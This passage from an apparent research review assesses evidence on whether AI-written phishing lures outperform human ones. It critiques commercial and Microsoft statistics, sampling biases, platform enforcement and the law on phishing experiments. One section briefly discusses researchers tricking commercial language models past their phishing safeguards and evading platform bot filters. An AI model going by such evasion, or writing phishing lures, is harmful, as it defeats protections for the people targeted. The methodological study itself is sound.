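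Even the reasons people give may not predict what they do. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 warning signs in simulated phishing emails sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Of these employees, 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 people suggest that clicking did not differ between types of warning sign. Volunteers in interviews, by contrast, readily name the signs that put them off. They may be describing how they judge a message when asked to, and they may rarely judge messages that way at work.

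Researchers could directly measure the gap between survey answers and responses to lures by splitting one group of people at random, showing the messages to one half in a survey and sending them to the other half as lures. None of these studies did this.

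## Evidence from commercial exercises and real attacks

Employers pay security companies to send their staff fake phishing emails, so these companies can test far more people than most university researchers can. Hoxhunt, which sells this kind of training, has compared AI's lures three times with those of its own red team, professionals who imitate attackers. These are the click rates from Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025):

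| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Written by the red team | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| AI minus red team, in points | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.53 |
| AI relative to red team, as published | 31% lower | 10% lower | 24% higher |

The rates are the percentage of users who clicked. Hoxhunt does not say whether it excludes messages that never arrived.

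### A 55% improvement with fewer clicks

Hoxhunt summarises the results as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to humans, from 31% below the red team to 24% above it. SecurityWeek reported this as AI having "improved spear phishing effectiveness by 55% since 2023". The relative gain came from a drop of almost half in the red team's click rate between 2023 and 2025, while the AI's rate fell slightly. If the red team had still been getting 4.2% in 2025, the AI would have been 34% behind, a wider gap than in 2023.

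Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) interprets the falling click rate for human-written lures as a sign that people had become better at spotting such messages. If so, the AI did improve, because it got nearly the same click rate from warier people. The rate for human-written lures may also have fallen because the red team's lures got worse or because the recipients were different people. Hoxhunt warns that its 2023 rates are not directly comparable with later ones, because it used single prompts to ChatGPT in 2023 and later switched to an AI agent that it kept refining. The same warning applies to the 55% figure, which uses the 2023 rates as its baseline.

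The last two rounds are better evidence of progress. The agent sent 70,000 messages in each round, and its click rate rose by 0.68 percentage points, plus or minus 0.16, while the red team's barely changed. The agent therefore probably improved over those few months. Its lead over the red team in March 2025 was still small in absolute terms, at about five extra clicks per thousand messages.

### What Hoxhunt leaves out

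Hoxhunt does not publish how many human-written messages it sent. If it was also 70,000, the AI's lead in March 2025 was 0.53 ± 0.16 percentage points. The same lead would be statistically significant with as few as about 3,200 human-written messages. The number of different lures the red team wrote, also unpublished, is therefore a bigger concern than chance variation among recipients. If thousands of people received the same few emails, one ineffective email could account for the whole gap.

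Hoxhunt does not mention random assignment in its description of the method either. The agent had each recipient's role and country, among other details, but Hoxhunt does not say whether the red team tailored its messages in the same way. The agent also worked on two tasks, inventing new lures and improving lures that people had already written. There are no separate results for the two tasks, so the 24% lead could be partly due to the people who wrote the original lures.

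Even the published sample sizes need care. The 2.5 million users Hoxhunt mentions are the pool from which it drew recipients. A Hoxhunt press release gives more than 53,000 users for the 2023 round. Hoxhunt's *AI phishing attacks now 24% more effective than humans* refers to "50,000+" simulations, while the main account gives 70,000 per round.

Osterman Research pointed out that all the recipients had trained on Hoxhunt's platform. People who had practised on the red team's emails might have learned to recognise its style, which would give the AI an advantage that a real attacker would not have. However, in November 2024 the red team did better than the AI against users with more than six months of training, which suggests that this did not happen.

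Hoxhunt sells the same agent to its customers and uses the results to argue that they should replace conventional awareness courses with its own type of training. This commercial interest is a good reason to want the missing numbers before relying on the click rates, even though the rates may be accurate.

### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft (2025) stated that AI-automated phishing emails achieved click rates of 54%, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". These figures come from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues on 101 volunteers, but readers could easily assume that Microsoft had measured them among its customers, because it screens five billion emails a day.

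Shortly after the click rates, in the same paragraph, Microsoft gives the estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable and cites the 2024 preprint of that experiment in a note. Both click rates and the profit estimate match the preprint. However, the note follows the profit estimate and describes only that finding, so the click rates look like Microsoft's own data.

The 54% click rate is based on only 14 clicks and the 12% rate on 3. The 95% interval for their ratio therefore runs from about 1.5 to 14, so "a 4.5x increase" is far too precise. The "standard attempts" were a single toned-down spam email. Microsoft also left out the human experts' email, which did just as well as the AI's.

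The figure lost more of its context as Microsoft reused it. Microsoft's infographic *AI's double-edged influence* (2025) gives no source beside the figure, and an endnote credits all data to the company's incident-response team unless otherwise stated. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes the figure as something "we are seeing" when attackers use AI and calls it a "450% increase" in effectiveness, although going from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%. Its only footnote cites the 2025 report. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* presented the numbers as Microsoft's findings.

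The same 17 clicks appear in the experiment, the Microsoft report and the later blog post. They are not evidence about the success of real attacks.

### Attackers use AI, but how much does it help?

Plenty of evidence shows that criminals use AI for phishing. *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes EvilTokens, a group that sells phishing tools to other criminals and uses AI to personalise messages. Its AI-enabled attacks reportedly rose by 1,380% in 2026. That figure counts attacks launched, and a service can grow that fast because it is cheap and easy to use, even if each message works no better than before.

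Until recently, AI seems to have written only a small share of phishing emails. Hoxhunt estimated that AI wrote between 0.7% and 4.7% of those that got past filters in 2024, and cited an estimate of 12% from the security company Mimecast. Sivesind (2026) reported in *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* that Hoxhunt now dates the real shift to December 2025. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*, the change was still mainly that traditional phishing had become more convincing and quicker to produce, with no completely new attacks.

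Hoxhunt also quotes an estimate by the security company SlashNext that phishing had increased by 4,151% since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If that is right and AI wrote 12% of the emails, AI-written emails would account for only about an eighth of the increase, and the rest could have had other causes. This is a rough check, because the two figures come from different companies with different data.

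Microsoft's 2025 report says that identity-based attacks, in which someone tries to get into an account, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. It suggests that the rise "may reflect" attackers using AI to write convincing lures. But the report also attributes more than 97% of identity attacks to password guessing, which requires no lure. If both figures count the same kinds of attack, better lures can explain very little of the rise. The infographic omits the "may" and prints the 32% figure under the heading "AI makes identity attacks easier".

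Some reports on "AI phishing" describe lures that mention AI products but could have been written without AI. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described criminals using the names of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek as bait, for example in a fake ChatGPT email meant to collect credit card details.

Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline* (2026) gives Microsoft's counts for Teams, the company's workplace chat and calling service. By June 2026, malicious call attempts were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, and phishing messages had also increased during the spring. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft Teams is getting a suite new AI features to crack down*, reported that the rise had led Microsoft to add AI features that watch for scams. The counts cover phishing of every kind, so they cannot show what caused the rise, whether AI wrote more of the messages, or whether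 AI-written messages worked better.

Email detections fell over the same months, from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. Microsoft attributed sustained declines in several phishing techniques partly to its action against Tycoon2FA, a criminal subscription service that at its peak accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that email phishing was rising sharply again by the end of September. These totals are a poor guide to what AI contributes, because closing one service can change them this much.

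### Why observed attacks give no click rate

Calculating a click rate requires a count of all the messages sent, including the ones that failed. Companies see the attacks that their filters catch, and investigators see many of the attacks that succeed, but a lure that someone ignores may leave no record. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 lures succeed, a rate of 2%. If investigators find all 20 successes and only 80 of the failures, the rate appears to be 20%. If AI-written lures succeed equally often but are harder for filters to spot, investigators might find only 40 of the failures, and the AI lures would appear much more effective, with a rate of 33%.

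Attackers also choose both their targets and their tools. Suppose that AI makes no difference to success, that skilled gangs succeed with 5% of their messages and that unskilled ones succeed with 1%. Each group sends 1,000 messages. The skilled gangs use AI for 800 of theirs and the unskilled ones for 200:

| | Sent by skilled gangs | Sent by unskilled gangs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 800 | 200 | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |
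| Without AI | 200 | 800 | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |

AI appears to more than double the success rate only because the more skilled criminals adopted it first. If novices were the keenest users, the comparison would understate AI's effect instead. Even perfect records of every message would not remove this bias.

It is also hard to tell which messages AI wrote. If AI wrote 3% of phishing emails, a detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest would put AI's share at about 6%, and people would have written most of the emails it flagged. Such mistakes mix the two groups, which makes any true difference in their success rates look smaller. Many lures are probably written partly by a person and partly by AI, since a criminal can edit a model's draft or ask a model to correct an old template.

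### What real attacks show that experiments cannot

Experiments end when the target reaches a harmless page, but real attackers go on to pursue a goal. Among the cases where Microsoft's incident responders could determine a motive, the motive was data theft in 37%, extortion in 33% and espionage alone in only 4%. Microsoft also found that business email compromise made up 2% of the threats it observed but 21% of attack outcomes, ahead of ransomware at 16%.

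A complete attack often depends on more than one message. Microsoft describes attackers who flood someone's inbox with thousands of subscription emails, then pose as IT support on Teams and offer to fix the problem. In another technique, the attacker usually makes contact through a messaging app, sometimes posing as a trusted colleague, and persuades the victim to enter a code that gives the attacker access to the account without a password. A language model could help with these conversations even if it did not raise the click rate of a first message, and an experiment that sends each person one link would not measure that help.

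Real cases also show what happens after a victim clicks. Tycoon2FA's customers captured passwords together with the tokens that keep a user signed in, so they could stay in an account even after its owner changed the password. Microsoft linked the service to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023 and to tens of millions of emails a month. These figures show harm on a scale that no experiment could ethically reproduce, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because a compromised organisation could represent one click or hundreds.

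Real attacks can also be fast. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. It averaged fewer than two people per organisation, so a security team that spotted the message would have had few colleagues to warn. This kind of automation does not require a language model, and the figure is for people reached, whether or not they were deceived.

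Investigations can also reveal whether attackers needed a lure at all. Phishing or other social engineering started 28% of the breaches in Microsoft's 2025 incident-response data. In a November 2026 summary of its latest annual report, Microsoft (2026) said that AI-orchestrated attacks were still rare and people directed most complex intrusions. It had seen some intrusions resembling the first documented automated ransomware attack, from July 2026. In those intrusions, the attackers consistently got in through known flaws in internet-facing software, so a more persuasive message would have made no difference.

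## How platforms stop such experiments, and what that does to the results

A harmless phishing experiment looks much like real phishing to a platform, because in both cases an unfamiliar account, often run by software, sends links to strangers under a false pretence. The platform's defences against criminals can therefore end an experiment or distort its results.

### Where a platform can step in

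Platforms first check for fake accounts at sign-up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and detects millions more, often within minutes, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. An executive from X told the UK Foreign Affairs Committee that X blocks billions of attempts a day (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Researchers whose accounts fail at this stage have no click rates to publish, so the published experiments probably overstate how often such accounts survive.

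Platforms also control how software can use an account. X's *Developer Guidelines* require automated accounts to carry a label and name their operator, and developers need X's approval before an AI system posts replies. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in February 2026 X stopped software from replying to people unless they had first mentioned or quoted the account. According to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's changelog, this was a response to spam written by language models. X also placed new limits on automated mentions of other users, but large business customers are exempt from all of these changes.

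SNAP_R and Bossetta's account both worked by mentioning strangers. A researcher who followed the new reply rule could write only to people who had already contacted the account, and those people would presumably trust it more than strangers would.

Since April 2026, X has charged most software users 20 cents for a post containing a link, compared with 1.5 cents for an ordinary post. This could make tailoring more attractive. If generic messages have a 4% click rate and cost nothing to write, while AI-tailored ones have a 10% click rate and cost three cents, the charge raises the cost per click from nothing to $5 for generic messages and from 30 cents to $2.30 for tailored ones. This applies only to senders who use X's official interface.

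Platforms limit how many messages an account can send in a given time, so an experiment takes more days, and the news and people's habits may change before it ends. A researcher's harmless page should pass a platform's link checks, but X also bans links that mislead people about their destination.

Recipients can report a suspicious account, but platforms often don't remove it. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts reported a sample of fake accounts to seven platforms. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of those reported to it, and X had removed 2.5%.

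A platform can suspend an account or restrict it, for example by stopping it from posting automatically. If the platform also deletes the account's posts, the experiment loses the clicks they would have received later. SNAP_R's click rate was 17% after two hours and at least 30% after two days, so it could have lost almost half its clicks if its posts had been deleted after two hours.

### What Bossetta lost on the third day

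Bossetta selected about 196 users for the second part of his study and planned to contact them over four days. On the third day, the seventh day of sending overall, Twitter blocked automated posting from his account. He reported results only for the first two days, which covered 98 users. The account had also often been flagged as a bot, according to *Replicating Spearphishing Methods in Scholarly Research*, a note on a talk he gave.

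Including the missing half of the users would have reduced the margin of error on the overall click rate only from about 7 percentage points to 5, and on the difference between the parties from 13 points to about 10. The complete study still could not have shown that left-wing and right-wing users were equally susceptible.

The interruption barely changed the mix of users. Right-wing users made up 59% of those selected for the second part and 58% of those in its results. But the group sizes suggest that Bossetta contacted one party on each day, as he had in the first part. Each party was due to be contacted over two days but was contacted on only one, so any difference between the parties in the second part could equally be a difference between Monday and Tuesday. If Twitter had acted a day later, the results would have covered nearly three times as many right-wing users as left-wing ones.

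He could have avoided both problems by mixing the parties within each day's batch, so that a restriction would cut both groups at the same point. An experiment on uplift needs the same precaution. If researchers send all the generic messages first and the personalised ones second, a restriction falls entirely on the personalised group.

### How often platforms catch fake accounts

For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues tested eight platforms in the summer of 2024. They used software to publish a harmless AI-generated post on each, usually just the word "test", and watched for any reaction until the end of July.

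Facebook and Instagram each suspended three of the team's four accounts. The Instagram suspensions also cut off access to Threads, which is linked to Instagram. TikTok repeatedly required the software to prove it was human but did not remove the post or label it as AI-generated. X, Mastodon and LinkedIn took no action, although the bots broke their rules. Reddit also took no action, but the post there broke no rule.

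Facebook and Instagram each caught three accounts out of four, so the claim in the paper's abstract that all the platforms failed to detect and prevent the bots is too harsh. The results for X, Mastodon and LinkedIn are weak evidence because each comes from a single account. A platform that catches 90% of such accounts would still miss a single test account 10% of the time. The bots contacted nobody, for ethical and legal reasons, so the test cannot show how the platforms would have treated an account that sent links to strangers.

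Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran a much larger test between September and November 2025 for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. They bought fake likes, comments, shares and followers for posts they had published themselves, and identified about 30,000 fake accounts that had delivered them. They then counted how much the platforms removed:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement removed after four weeks |
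|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. Without VKontakte, a Russian network, the average falls to 43%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two conflicting figures for engagement on TikTok.

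Enforcement has become stronger, but five weeks is still a long time for a phishing experiment, which may be over in days. The accounts that the researchers created to publish their own posts lasted even longer. About two months after the start, Bluesky removed all of the four on its platform, and X removed two of four. The table also shows that Bluesky removed more than half of the fake accounts but none of their activity, so removing an account does not always undo what the account did.

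The platforms' own figures are very large but harder to interpret. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. An X executive told the Foreign Affairs Committee that X suspended about 799 million accounts for spam and manipulation in 2024, and several hundred million more in late 2025. He added that X stops many such accounts before they post anything.

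These numbers count only the fakes the companies caught. Meta's 99.9% is a share of the accounts it acted against, so it could be just as high even if Meta missed half of all fakes. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active users in that quarter. In the previous quarter, the estimate was 4% and Meta acted against fewer accounts (692 million). More removals can therefore mean that people are creating more fakes, rather than that fewer survive.

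Platforms also act against content that breaks no rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, so roughly one action in eleven was wrong. This figure covers rules of every kind, but it is a reason not to assume that a platform that restricts an experiment has recognised a lure.

### How filtering can look like persuasion

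Suppose that a researcher sends 1,000 generic messages and 1,000 personalised ones. The platform's filters let through 60% of the generic messages, perhaps because identical posts are easy to spot, and 90% of the personalised ones. People click on 10% of the messages they receive, whichever kind they get:

| | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks ÷ sent | Clicks ÷ delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
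| Generic | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | 6% | 10% |
| Personalised | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% | 10% |

Counting messages sent, personalisation seems to make phishing 1.5 times as effective. The difference is 3 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.3, so it is statistically significant, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain. Yet personal details did not persuade anyone to click. The whole effect comes from the filters, as a simple product shows:

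clicks per message sent = share delivered × clicks per message delivered

The ratio of the two arms' clicks per message sent is the ratio of their delivery rates (90 ÷ 60 = 1.5) multiplied by the ratio of their click rates once delivered (10 ÷ 10 = 1).

The 30 extra clicks would still benefit an attacker on that platform, so uplift there should be estimated from clicks per message sent. Clicks per message delivered is a better measure for judging whether the result might apply to another platform. It should also stay useful for longer, because a platform can change its filters quickly.

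The delivered rate has its own bias if filters protect some people more than others. In a variation on the example, half of the recipients are cautious people with strict privacy settings, who click on 5% of the lures they see. The other half click on 15%. The filters block 80% of the generic messages and 20% of the personalised ones sent to the cautious half, and nothing sent to the rest:

| | Delivered to cautious people | Delivered to others | Clicks | Clicks ÷ sent | Clicks ÷ delivered |
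|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 100 | 500 | 80 | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Personalised | 400 | 500 | 95 | 9.5% | 10.6% |

Personalised messages now get more clicks per message sent but fewer per message delivered, even though recipients with strict settings and those without both find them as convincing as generic ones. The rate per message delivered is misleading because the generic messages mostly reached people who click readily. Comparing personalised and generic messages separately within each group would reveal this, but only if the researcher knows which recipients have strict settings.

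On a social platform, a researcher may not know which messages arrived. Radivojevic and colleagues note that platforms reserve the right to show a post to fewer people, and the sender may not be able to tell whether nobody saw a post or everybody ignored it. Twitter gave Bossetta a count of how often each of his posts had appeared on a screen, but his own checks had inflated the counts, so he could not use them. His click rates are therefore best read as shares of messages sent.

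Suspensions cause a different problem, because they block every message an account has yet to send. If one account sends both generic and personalised messages, the generic ones may get it suspended, which stops the personalised ones too. If each arm has its own account, a suspension can end one arm, and the researcher can't tell whether the messages or chance caused it. A fair comparison of how long each kind of account survives would need many accounts in each arm, however many recipients each account writes to.

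### Too small to measure or too large to hide

Bossetta limited the first part of his study to 40 users, partly to avoid detection, and completed it. Twitter intervened in the second part, when he tried to reach more people. Distinguishing a 10% click rate from a 4% one takes about 560 people split between two arms, four times as many as he reached in total.

The more messages an experiment sends, the more likely the platform is to restrict it before it finishes. If each message had a 0.5% chance of triggering a restriction, the chance of finishing an experiment with *N* messages would be 0.995 to the power of *N*, which is 82% for 40 messages, 50% for 138 and 6% for 560. The 0.5% is invented, and the real risk per message probably rises as more are sent, because a pattern becomes easier to spot.

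Researchers could disguise a larger experiment, and Bossetta took some steps to avoid Twitter's bot filters. But the same lures would then get more or fewer clicks per message sent depending on how well the researchers hid them. Publishing how they hid them could also help real attackers.

Disguising messages is especially damaging to the generic arm. If the researcher varies the wording of a generic message to get it through, it no longer matches what attackers without AI would send in bulk, so the experiment loses its baseline. Heiding and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they toned down their spam email.

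Bossetta's reasonable reply to this kind of objection was that live experiments also test how well platforms respond to malicious accounts, and he found that Twitter responded relatively quickly. If he had been a criminal, Twitter's restriction would have protected about 98 of the people he had selected. It is arguably more useful to know that a crude campaign gets 27 clicks before the platform stops it than to know its click rate alone.

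But this was only one account, and another might have lasted a day or a month. Bossetta also could not say what triggered the restriction. It might have been the number of posts, a complaint from a recipient or something else. To measure enforcement, researchers would have to repeat the test with many accounts and record how long each one lasted and how many people it reached before it was restricted. They might also need permission to publish, since X bars developers from releasing research on rule-breaking behaviour without its written consent.

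Researchers could also study delivery and persuasion separately. The Riga researchers measured enforcement without sending lures to anyone, by buying fake activity only for their own posts. Volunteers could let researchers send lures to their accounts and record which ones arrived. A separate experiment without filters could measure how often people click. Multiplying the delivery rate by the click rate would estimate the clicks per message sent. The estimate would be wrong if the platform filtered the volunteers' messages differently from other people's, or if the people best protected by filters were also the least likely to click. But each part could be large enough to give a precise answer, which a single covert experiment probably could not.

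The platform could make these experiments much easier by cooperating. Both university trials bypassed the university's spam filters, and a platform could similarly let an approved set of harmless lures through, or tell the researchers afterwards which messages it had blocked. But it would then have to knowingly allow researchers to deceive its users.

### When the AI provider steps in

The company that provides the language model can also interfere with an experiment, even before any message reaches the social platform. Major providers forbid customers to use their models for phishing and train the models to refuse requests for it. Many also screen customers' requests and can close their accounts.

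Suppose a researcher asks a model to write lures for the 1,000 people in one arm of an experiment, and it refuses for 300 of them. The other 700 each receive a lure, and 70 click. The click rate is 10% of messages sent but 7% of people assigned to the arm. Leaving out the 300 would undo the randomisation if the model refused more often for some people than for others, for example for those whose lure was meant to come from a colleague rather than a company.

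Neither number measures what an attacker would achieve. An attacker whose request is refused could try another model, write the message by hand or send a generic one. If a generic message gets clicks from 4% of people, sending it to the remaining 300 would add 12 clicks, for a total of 82, or 8.2%. Researchers should decide beforehand what happens after a refusal, and report the number of refusals.

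A model may also write a weaker message than requested, for example by leaving out the urgency, not naming a real organisation or adding a warning that the message is an example. This is harder to notice than a refusal because the researcher still gets a message to send. If the AI's lures do worse than a person's, the reason could be the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Reviewers who don't know who wrote each message could check whether the AI and human messages meet the same brief. The provider can also change its safeguards during a study, so the dates and the exact model version matter.

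Results from a restricted model help show what an ordinary customer could do with that product. They are a poor guide to what the underlying model could do, or to what attackers could do with models that have fewer safeguards. Czybik and colleagues avoided depending on a provider by running open models, but an open model can still refuse requests because of its training.

If researchers tricked a commercial model into complying, the results would partly reflect their skill at tricking it, just as hiding from a platform makes results depend partly on skill at hiding. A provider could instead give approved researchers a version with fewer restrictions. If one arm received lures from that version and another received lures from the public one, the difference in results between the arms would show how much protection the safeguards provide.

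## What platform terms and the law allow

A phishing experiment on a large platform would break the platform's rules in several ways, even if every link were harmless. Breaking those rules is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime. European law now limits which rules the largest platforms can enforce against researchers, but this protection applies to reading users' posts, not to sending them lures.

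### The rules a lure would break

Many lures come from a sender who does not exist. X's policy on fake activity, *Authenticity* (2025), allows pseudonyms but forbids made-up identities used to deceive people. LinkedIn allows each member one account in their real name, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks websites' terms. Meta's terms tell Facebook users to go by their everyday name. Reddit has looser rules, and most of its users are anonymous. But it forbids misleading impersonation of a person or organisation, so a lure from an invented stranger might be acceptable there, while one posing as a real bank would not be.

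X lets software send a private message only to someone who has written to the account first, and LinkedIn bars members from using bots to send messages. Meta's *Spam* policy forbids posting "at very high frequencies" and allows Meta to act at lower frequencies if the posts are repetitive. Because generic messages are more repetitive than personalised ones, the generic arm of an experiment would break Meta's rule at a lower frequency.

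A link can break platform rules even if its destination is harmless. Meta forbids links that promise one type of content and deliver something substantially different, so a supposed news story that leads to a survey is not allowed. X's ban on phishing scams covers only attempts to get money, property or private information, but X separately bans misleading links.

Collecting facts about recipients breaks further rules. X forbids developers to profile users without consent or infer their political affiliation, yet Bossetta's design depended on knowing which party each person preferred. X may allow aggregate analysis that stores no usernames, but the sender of a tailored message has to know who the recipient is. According to ConductAtlas, LinkedIn's ban on copying profiles includes copying by hand.

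None of these rules has an exception for experiments on users. Meta's spam policy lists three exceptions, all about promotion or running pages. X approves of academic research on public conversation trends, but tells developers that its bans on deceptive bots and uninvited contact have no exceptions. The research programmes at Meta, LinkedIn and Reddit give researchers data, but not permission to contact people.

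X's approval process for AI replies does not allow most lures, because even an approved account must not pose as a human. None of the four platforms appears to publish a way to request permission to deceive users.

The usual penalty for breaking a platform's terms is suspension, and on X, opening a new account to get around a suspension is a further violation. Under X's terms, anyone who breaks them by viewing more than a million posts in a day also owes $15,000 per million posts. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, warned in 2024 that this clause would stifle independent research. A phishing experiment would be unlikely to trigger it, because reading 200 posts by each of 1,000 people means viewing only 200,000 posts.

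### Reading, testing and intervening

Researchers can get permission to read public data, to test a system's security or to intervene on users. People often confuse these permissions, but having one does not give a researcher the others:

| Permission to | Where it can come from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Read public data | Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, or a platform's research programme | Contacting the people who posted it |
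| Test a system's security | A company's published policy on reporting flaws | Deceiving the people who use the system |
| Intervene on users | An agreement with the platform, plus ethics approval | Posing as another company, or ignoring data-protection law |

Permission to collect public posts would let a researcher work out what 1,000 people are interested in, but not send them anything. A researcher invited to look for flaws in a platform's link filter could send test links between their own accounts. Sending those links to strangers would also test the strangers, and vulnerability disclosure policies usually forbid it. The template policy that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for federal agencies explicitly excludes phishing from the testing it authorises.

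A platform's permission to send lures would not be enough either, because a platform cannot waive its users' legal rights or authorise a researcher to use a bank's name.

### What Article 40 gives researchers

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its Article 40 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large. X, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn have had this status since 2023. Reddit received it in August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

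Researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep personal data secure and request only what their research needs. They must also use the data only for research that helps people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to consumers. They do not have to work for a university or live in the EU (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026).

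Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator normally decides within 80 working days whether to request the data from the platform.

This could be useful for studying phishing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and engaged with. A researcher could use these records to count how many people saw a known phishing post and how many clicked, even for lures that failed. Investigators of real attacks usually lack that information. The examples also include results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries different versions of a feature on different users.

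However, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request if the data would expose serious weaknesses in its security, and it might well argue that records of its filters would do so. Legal scholar Daphne Keller notes in *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the service the Commission designated does not include private messages on Facebook. The records also could not show whether personalisation caused more clicks, because attackers do not send their lures at random.

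### The fine against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. *Commission Decision* (European Commission, 2025) divides this into €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, €35 million for an inadequate advert archive and €45 million for a misleading "verified" badge. The badge can help phishers by making an impostor look genuine. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission thought the badge exposed users to impersonation scams.

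X at first charged researchers for access, and later rejected most applications. In the decision, Marsh and Seiling found an acceptance rate of 4.7% for May 2024. X also prohibited scraping, the automated copying of web pages, without its written consent. One researcher told the Commission that ethics boards were unlikely to approve projects that violate platforms' terms. Those terms can therefore stop a study without a lawsuit.

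X replied that researchers could have asked for permission to scrape. The Commission pointed out that X had not advertised this option and that nobody had used it. It also ruled that making eligible researchers ask first would cause an unlawful delay, because they can collect public data without X's help.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to provide free access, process applications faster and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. An outside auditor will then check the changes. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, considered the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of the audit arrangements.

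Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, warn that X has agreed only to drop the contractual ban on scraping, so it might still use technical means to block researchers.

Scraping matters because official research tools leave out many posts. Bekavac and Palmieri used accounts they controlled to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around two elections, then looked for the same posts in the platforms' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they had broken the rules. A new phishing account with few followers could be missed for either reason.

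### Why Article 40 does not cover lures

Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to give researchers access to data and sets conditions on its use. It does not give researchers a right to post, send messages or create accounts.

The passage in the X decision that comes closest to supporting an experiment is about scraping. The Commission wrote that automated collection lets researchers study X's recommendation and advertising systems by "observing how they react to specific stimuli". The passage explains why researchers need to collect data for themselves, which falls well short of giving them a right to deceive users. A researcher could argue that a lure is a stimulus and that the platform's filter is the system under study, but the systems the passage names are ones that choose what people see.

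The accounts Bekavac and Palmieri used are near the limit of what an exemption for scraping could cover. They gave platforms false information about who was reading, which was a kind of intervention, but their purpose was to collect what the platforms displayed rather than to persuade users to do anything. The exemption would not have helped if the same accounts had sent links to strangers under a false pretence.

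Once X changes its terms, an eligible researcher could collect someone's public posts without breaching the contract, then breach it by sending that person a lure based on those posts. It is also unclear whether writing the lure would count as using the data "solely" for research on systemic risks. The Commission interprets this phrase broadly, but the X case did not involve an experiment on users.

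### Computer-misuse law in the United States

Christopher Soghoian's *Legal Risks for Phishing Researchers* (2008) examines four studies that sent phishing messages to people who had not consented, and describes which legal risks the researchers avoided and which they could not. It then introduces the most dangerous areas of American law and suggests precautions.

At the time, breaking a website's terms could plausibly lead to a criminal conviction. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, after she helped create a fake MySpace profile to deceive a teenager. Prosecutors had argued that violating MySpace's terms made her access to the site unauthorised. A judge overturned the verdict the following year.

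Courts have since read the Act more narrowly. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the Act by creating fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, even if the sites' terms prohibited it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for a bribe had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive.

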